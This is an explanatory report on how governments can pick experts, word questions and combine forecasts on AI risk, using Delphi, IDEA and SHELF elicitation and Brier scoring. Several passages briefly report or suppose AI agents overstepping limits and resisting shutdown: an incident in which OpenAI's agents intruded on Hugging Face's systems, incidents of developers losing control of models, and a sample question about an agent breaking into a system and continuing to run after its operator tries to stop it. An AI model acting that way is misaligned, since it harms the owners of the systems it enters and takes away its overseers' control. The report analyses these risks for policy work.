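# How governments should combine divided expert advice on fast-moving AI risks

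## What governments ask AI experts, and how far the answers differ

Governments consult experts on artificial intelligence (AI) because officials must make decisions that depend on technical facts few of them can judge. They want to know what the most capable systems can do, what harm could follow, how likely it is and how soon it might come. The evidence is recent and changes within months, and specialists who know it well give answers that can differ by a factor of a hundred. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

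### Three advisory bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It reviews the science of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Between the two editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued a first "Key Update" to the report, on capabilities and risks.

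The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI once a year for a Global Dialogue of governments, and has no power to regulate. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

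The EU AI Act Scientific Panel works closest to enforcement. The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable 24-month terms. They advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on applying the Act, and can alert the Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

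Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so if all three give a government the same view, those are not three independent opinions.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

Panels often express risk in words such as "likely", which readers interpret differently. Numbers make disagreement visible. A probability forecast assigns a figure between 0% and 100% to a statement that will turn out true or false by a set date.

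A single forecast is hard to judge. If an expert gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the expert may have been wrong or merely unlucky. With many forecasts, it is possible to test an expert's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If an expert is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. But calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that a fifth of the events on a list usually happen can answer 20% every time and be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

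The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For each question, one takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and then averages over all questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An expert who gives 10% to an event that happens scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 on that question, while a colleague who gave 60% scores 0.16. If the event had not happened, the first expert would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.36. An expert who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

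The squaring also gives experts a reason to be honest. An expert who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Scoring experts' forecasts works much less well for rare catastrophes. One expert might put the chance of a disaster within five years at 0.1% and another at 2%. If no disaster happens, they score 0.000001 and 0.0004, a gap so small that their scores on one ordinary question about next year's AI models would outweigh it. If the disaster does happen, the government learns which expert to trust only when it is too late.

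### The size of the divide

Some of the most detailed figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

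Panellists answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
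| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's risk estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The public gave a much lower estimate of 35%.

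In earlier forecasts, domain experts and superforecasters differed by a larger factor on human extinction than on global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Domain experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and superforecasters at 9%, roughly a factor of two. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%, a factor of six.

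A median does not show how widely individual answers vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave human extinction within 100 years a mean probability of 14.4%, with individual answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for a long exchange. By the end, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

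### Four sources of disagreement

Two experts can give different answers because they know different evidence, hold different models of how AI will develop, understand the question differently, or value outcomes differently. Addressing one of these causes does little to address the others.

The most obvious possible explanation for the disagreement is that experts have seen different evidence, since AI researchers do not all read the same literature. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who were familiar with safety concepts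 tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests, on thin evidence, that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and this may be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about the concept. Field also had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

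The survey offers better evidence that experts hold different models of how AI will behave. Field found that respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could switch them off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AI develops drives towards self-preservation and deserves serious worry. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.57 among people in industry.

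These findings call for some caution because about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of those researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Correlated beliefs also do not prove that experts fall into two camps with nobody in between. Indeed, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

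Two widely read texts from April 2025 rest on different models of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI systems that automate AI research and then improve very fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because real-world adoption sets the pace. The two sides later met at a workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, records that both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it probably would not be able to do virtually everything people can do before 2029. They still disagreed widely about the long run. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side calls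 the dispute "paradigmatic" and traces it to one expectation, that AI will begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years.

Two experts could both accept the LEAP medians, which put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If one puts that likelihood at 10% and the other at 90%, and intermediate scenarios are left aside, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. These differ by a factor of about three. For estimates to differ by a factor of a hundred, experts must also disagree about the risk within each scenario.

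Experts can also reach similar forecasts by different reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists in LEAP's fourth wave who agreed on the direction of AI's effects but gave conflicting reasons. Some saw a bubble in high valuations and the rush to build data centres, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

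Sometimes the experts are answering different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected anonymous estimates on 24 AI risks from 272 experts over three rounds. For one of these risks, AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%, assuming that nobody took new precautions. The LEAP medians for 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. But Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, while LEAP required the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues point to their looser definition when they compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments.

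LEAP's question about smaller harms lends this some support, because its threshold also included $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, which is much closer to 21.5%. But LEAP's figure should be the higher of the two, because its threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than a million. Part of the remaining gap may be due to Saeri and colleagues reporting means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians.

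A single question can also be read in several ways. In its first wave, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal distinguished three readings: the chance that progress is rapid, the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common answer, and the share of panellists who choose it.

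The chance that progress will be rapid and the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is not. That expert should put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The institute corrected its wording. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

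Experts' values affect their advice when they move from predicting what will happen to judging how bad it would be and what governments should do about it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They differed over whether the gains would spread without government help, which is a question about causes. They also differed over whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action on behalf of those it hurts, which is a question of values that employment statistics cannot answer.

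Koçak and colleagues used language models to sort thousands of such clashes by type. In the debate on existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 25.7% concerned forecasts, so differences in how speakers model AI made up about two-thirds. Present facts accounted for 19.0% of the disagreements, although they made up 38.6% of the support speakers gave for their views. Values accounted for 11.1%, but for about a third in the debate on AI companions. Values may be undercounted, because speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unspoken and the language models had to infer them. Podcast guests also differ from the members of a government panel.

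More data can settle disputes about present facts. Clearer wording removes differences of meaning, often before anyone has given an estimate. Differences in values call for negotiation or a political choice, which an expert panel has no special authority to make. Disputes over models of how AI will develop are the hardest to settle and, by this count, the largest group. Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow them, but a test needs a point on which the rival models make different predictions. Kokotajlo, Kapoor and their colleagues found few such points in the next several years. The United Nations panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

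### From panel to decision

A government or its secretariat chooses the experts and words the question. Organisers then elicit the experts' judgements, using a set procedure to get a probability or a range from each of them, and may test the experts' accuracy on questions whose answers the organisers already know. The judgements are then aggregated into one result by a formula, a discussion or a vote. The panel decides how much dissent to report beside that result and when to revise it. Officials weigh the result against the disadvantages of acting and of waiting, then make a decision. Any of these steps can hide a disagreement, whether or not it should be hidden. For example, a simple average of one camp's 0.12% and the other's 20% is about 10%, a figure that neither camp believes.

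## Choosing the experts and wording the question

A government partly determines the answer when it picks the panel. Field's five-point scale measures agreement that catastrophic AI risks are overstated. If all panelists held views typical of their group, a panel of nine industry people and one safety researcher would average 3.37, leaning towards agreement. A panel with equal numbers of each would average 2.57, leaning towards disagreement.

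### Who counts as an expert

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates for the EU panel to have a PhD or equivalent experience, proven scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas related to general-purpose AI, from cyberattacks to the measurement of computing power. It did not require them to show that their past forecasts had been accurate.

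The UN defines expertise more broadly. Its panel includes a physicist, a philosopher and a specialist in children's rights online, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chairs it with Bengio. Governments nominate the advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, which uses the report's earlier title, lists a deputy director in Kenya's technology ministry and the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Groups like these can advise on many kinds of harm, but perhaps only a few members can judge whether a model could evade monitoring.

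Quotas also change the mix of experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats on the panel for nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so at most 12 of the 60 seats can go to others. Each EEA country gets between one and three seats, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 49 EEA nationals and 11 others, including two Americans. Seven countries, including Germany and Poland, have reached the limit of three, so a fourth German would lose out to a less qualified applicant from a country with only one member.

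The UN allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. However, nationality is a poor guide to where people work. Only two members are American, but the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that at least eight hold posts at US universities.

Balancing a panel by profession may matter less than it seems. In the first three waves of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when about 5% would be expected by chance. Most of those questions concerned AI's progress and uptake. On risk, safety researchers and industry differ widely, so a panel with balanced professions could still lean heavily to one side.

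Some suitable people never apply. The UN received over 2,600 applications for 40 seats, but that number does not show who stayed away. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, members serve three years without pay, which is easier for a professor with a secure post than for someone at a small research group. The EU pays members for assigned tasks, but it also publishes their declarations of interests, which may put some candidates off.

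### Whether company staff should have a seat

AI company staff see unreleased models, internal test results and failures that outsiders may never hear about. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* argues that current AI governance rests on the false assumption that regulators can see how companies develop their most advanced systems. But company staff have a stake in the answer, because a finding of high risk could bring rules that cost their employer money.

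*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the European Commission, argues for excluding experts with conflicts of interest. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The council also warned that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, and that the companies could get the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial.

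The EU rules are less strict than that. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family. Declared interests do not automatically disqualify anyone, so a researcher who left a company just before applying could join and bring some inside knowledge, though in this field it would soon be out of date.

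A panel can also hear company staff as witnesses. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a main committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. A separate industry council would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on its drafts. Morse and colleagues expected companies to share more if these meetings were regular. Each working group would also have 15 to 20 members, and up to three of them could have industry ties.

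The EU has adopted a version of this. Its panel can hold hearings with outsiders and must publish the conclusions. Companies can join a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Witnesses choose what to disclose. The EU panel can partly make up for this by asking the Commission to demand information from a company that provides a general-purpose model, but only if the panel knows what to ask for.

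The UN seats company staff on its AI panel and requires them to disclose their interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four of the 40 members with primary posts at big US technology firms: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Because they are on the panel, other members can question them throughout the drafting, and they can correct technical mistakes before publication.

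Disclosure works best when members also step aside from decisions that affect their employer. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reports that Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government-backed agency, took a role at Anthropic and will recuse himself from matters involving the company. Recusal is practical when an agency awards a contract, but much harder on a panel that estimates the risk from advanced AI in general, because almost every question affects every large developer.

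The case for hearing industry staff as witnesses looks strongest, although its supporters argue from incentives and legitimacy more than from measured accuracy. Industry staff in LEAP made forecasts similar to those of other experts, which suggests they can be useful sources on what AI will be able to do. However, only 20 of the 76 worked at one of five leading AI companies, and the heads of such companies have predicted much faster progress. Field's results give more reason for caution about industry views on how dangerous AI is. A panel could therefore take evidence from company staff on capabilities and leave the estimate of harm to members without a stake.

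### The dispute over the UN panel's interests and funders

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and to keep doing so once appointed. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it explicitly covered potential and perceived conflicts. The final resolution requires donors' contributions to be public but does not require this of members' declarations.

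Some governments objected from the start to the UN's choice of experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel. The United States criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office had independently reviewed the candidates. Ukraine saw a potential conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

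The dispute over the UN AI panel's funding began after its preliminary report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. The panel had not published the amounts, the conditions attached or its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was no evidence of capture, but asked for individual declarations like those in the European Medicines Agency's searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead keeps its experts' forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended the AI panel.

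In September 2026, Ahmed reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The UN's general position, set out before the article appeared, was that members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that the UN assessed declarations of interest before nominating anyone and agreed recusals where necessary.

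Those safeguards address members' interests and pressure from the UN itself, but they do not show what donors asked for or received. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the terms of donations and pooling them, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. Outsiders also cannot check a recusal without knowing the interest behind it. Publishing the declarations, as the EU does, would help with this.

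Experts can also have conflicts of interest when no company is involved. Bengio advises the UK's Alignment Project, which funds safety research. He also founded the non-profit LawZero, where he leads a project that the Alignment Project funds. Kahl reports that LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756. The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about declarations of interest and recusals. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but asks who checks how one expert's several roles affect each other.

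### Why shared errors matter more than numbers

Averaging many estimates helps because one expert's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. But if all the experts rely on the same misleading test result, they err in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove the error.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between experts' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate, so that their errors have the same variance, σ². The variance of the error in their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

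Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation r | 40 experts count as | 60 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The EU panel has 60 members and the UN panel has 40. If the correlation between experts is 0.3, the EU's 20 extra members add the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent expert. A panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3, more than either panel.

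The figure of 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophes that have not happened, although a panel could estimate it from its members' errors on short-term questions. It cannot be estimated from agreement alone, since experts who agree may all be correct.

Shared training, data and employers raise r, as does hearing a respected colleague's estimate before giving one's own. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten of its affiliates on the EU panel and four on the UN panel. Belonging to the same network does not prove that people make the same mistakes, but it is a reason to check. A common source of evidence may matter more. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN's preliminary report relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities, despite including a warning about developers assessing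 their own systems.

To lower r, organisers can recruit people who use different methods and data, and collect their estimates separately before any discussion. Limiting the number of members from any one institution may also help. Diversity has a drawback if it brings in people who know much less, because the formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, and poorly informed members add errors of their own.

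### Wording the question

A panel's choice of subject can favour one explanation. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to an incident in which OpenAI's agents intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treated this mainly as a failure to align the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight, though the brief did discuss legal liability. The same choice arises in wording a question. "How likely are agents to escape control?" directs experts to the behaviour of models, while "How likely are developers to let agents break into other systems?" directs them to the conduct of companies.

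A question is hard to answer when its definitions combine several claims. LEAP's "rapid" scenario for 2030 included AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. An expert might expect two of these and doubt the rest, so LEAP asked which of three scenarios would be the closest match.

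The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report in 2025 after outside criticism. It restored the words about the closest match, which it had at first left out. Those words matter because the closest of three scenarios may still be far from what happens. The institute had also treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. It could correct that wording but could not recover the probability, because it had never asked for one. An expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

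Time limits matter just as much. An expert who thinks an event has a 1% chance each year should give it about 10% over ten years and 22% over 25, so two experts with identical beliefs can give very different answers if they interpret "soon" differently. Thresholds of harm have a similar effect, as shown by the gap between LEAP's figures for smaller harms and those for the death of a tenth of humanity.

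Suppose an official asks a panel, "Could AI agents soon escape human control and cause serious damage?" Almost any expert could answer yes, and no later event would prove them wrong. A version that the panel can score might read:

> What is the probability that, during 2027, an AI agent will enter another organisation's computer system without permission, keep running there for at least an hour after its operator tries to stop it, and cause at least €10 million in direct losses?

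The organisers would name three judges in advance, and the judges would decide the answer by 31 March 2028 from public incident reports and court records. If they found no such event, the answer would be no, even if an incident had happened but not been disclosed. Experts would therefore partly be forecasting how openly companies report. The question also leaves out slower ways of losing control. A panel would need several questions like it, including some with higher and lower thresholds of damage.

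To compare policies, the panel can ask experts for two conditional probabilities, one if a law requires outside testing of agents from January 2027 and one if no law does. Experts might give a higher probability for the case with the law simply because parliaments tend to pass such laws after alarming incidents. The panel should therefore tell them to assume the same incidents and the same AI systems in both cases up to the day the law takes effect. Only one of the two cases will happen, so the panel can score only the forecasts for that case.

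## Eliciting estimates: Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are protocols for getting numerical estimates from a panel of experts. In an ordinary meeting, the first figure anyone mentions pulls later ones towards it, and junior members hesitate to contradict senior ones, so all three protocols begin with estimates that each expert makes alone. Delphi and IDEA then combine the separate figures with a formula, while SHELF has the group agree on one result.

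### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s to replace expert meetings with a series of questionnaires. Experts receive the question, its definitions and often a summary of the evidence. Each returns an estimate with reasons. The organisers then send everyone the group's answers, perhaps as a median or a chart, and the reasons, all without names. Experts can revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or a planned number of rounds is over. The organisers usually report the median or average of the final answers.

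Experts can change their estimates a lot over several rounds of questions. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the fifth questionnaire the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check the true number, though, and people who see a median may move towards it just because others chose it.

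### IDEA and the four-step question

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts talk between them.

Experts first study the background material and make an initial estimate. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of how land use affects African wildlife, prepared experts for this step with a one-hour online meeting. Their comments there often led the organisers to revise the draft species groups. The organisers then sent out a recording, written instructions and a spreadsheet.

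Next, the experts see one another's answers and discuss why they differ. They try to agree on what the words mean, but not on the number. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula, often a simple average. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in biotechnology, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

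For a quantity, IDEA asks each expert four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The usual alternative is to ask for a range that the expert is, say, 90% sure contains the answer, but people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Asking instead for the lowest value first makes an expert look for reasons why the figure could be small, and asking for the highest value next does the same for large figures, before a best guess can anchor either one. The expert then judges how likely that range is to contain the answer, which seems to be easier than fitting a range to a percentage someone else chose.

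*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four questions in three studies with 79 health and ecology experts. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats, the four questions did better than a three-step format with a fixed confidence level, though the size of the advantage was very uncertain.

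### A worked example

Suppose a panel wants to estimate how many publicly documented cases there will be in 2027 of an AI agent entering another organisation's computer system without permission. Three experts give these invented answers:

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60, best guess 25, 60% confident | 10 to 90, best guess 30, 60% confident |
| B | 20 to 200, best guess 60, 80% confident | 20 to 200, best guess 60, 80% confident |
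| C | 200 to 3,000, best guess 800, 70% confident | 40 to 400, best guess 120, 80% confident |

During the discussion, the experts discover that C counted every computer system an agent entered, while A and B counted a whole campaign as one case. The organisers decide to count campaigns. C lowers their estimate from 800 to 120 but still expects more cases than the others. A raises their upper limit after hearing about a new type of attack.

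The ranges are not yet comparable, because A is only 60% confident and the others are 80% confident. A common adjustment stretches A's range around the best guess:

Adjusted lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / stated confidence

For A, this gives a lower bound of 30 − 20 × 80/60, or about 3, and an upper bound of 30 + 60 × 80/60 = 110. The three best guesses now average 70, with an average range of about 21 to 237. In the first round, the best guesses averaged 295, mostly because one person had understood the question differently.

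### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group produces a single probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is. Experts first receive a dossier of evidence and practise on a sample question. Each then privately states a plausible range, a median (the true value is equally likely to be above or below it) and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. A facilitator turns each expert's answers into a curve, shows all the curves together and asks the experts to explain the differences.

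The group then has to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This imaginary person has no stake in the answer and gives each argument its due weight. Experts can therefore accept the group's curve without giving up their own views. The facilitator tests the curve by reading out what it implies, such as a 5% chance of more than 300 cases, and adjusts it if the group finds that unreasonable.

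In the example above, A, B and C might settle on a median of 60 and quartiles of 35 and 110. Officials would get one coherent curve, but it would not show that C's best guess was four times A's.

*The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for people who build economic models of public health, lists SHELF, Delphi and the Cooke protocol among the leading protocols. The Cooke protocol weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers can already check.

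### How accurate the protocols are

Delphi has the longest record of tests. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments that compared it with other ways of getting estimates from a group. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students, who often answered general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists judging a new technology.

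Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion generally improved the estimates further. But every group used IDEA, so the study cannot show that IDEA works better than an ordinary meeting.

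Other evidence for IDEA is encouraging but comes partly from its developers. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, whose authors helped develop the protocol, reports that IDEA produced accurate predictions of which scientific findings other researchers could reproduce. The bioengineering team mentions early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Accuracy tests of SHELF are scarcer, partly because a workshop usually produces only a few distributions.

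These tests support having experts answer alone first and then see other people's reasons before the estimates are final, as all three protocols do. They provide little evidence about which protocol is best for AI. The test questions also had answers that researchers could check, unlike questions about the chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

### The MIT Delphi study

The largest use of Delphi on AI risk so far is the survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They recruited experts from 37 countries through their own database, referrals, professional networks and an open form. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or through referrals, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts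 who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, participants received anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers. For at least some questions, an AI-written summary appeared above the comments, so the summary's emphasis could have influenced answers in the next round.

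The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who expected moderate harm could also record a small chance of catastrophe.

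Everyone did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 included:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
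| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean estimate of at least 10%. With the precautions, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and all 24 stayed at or above 5%.

The fall between the two columns does not measure what any particular law would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The risks also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into one overall probability.

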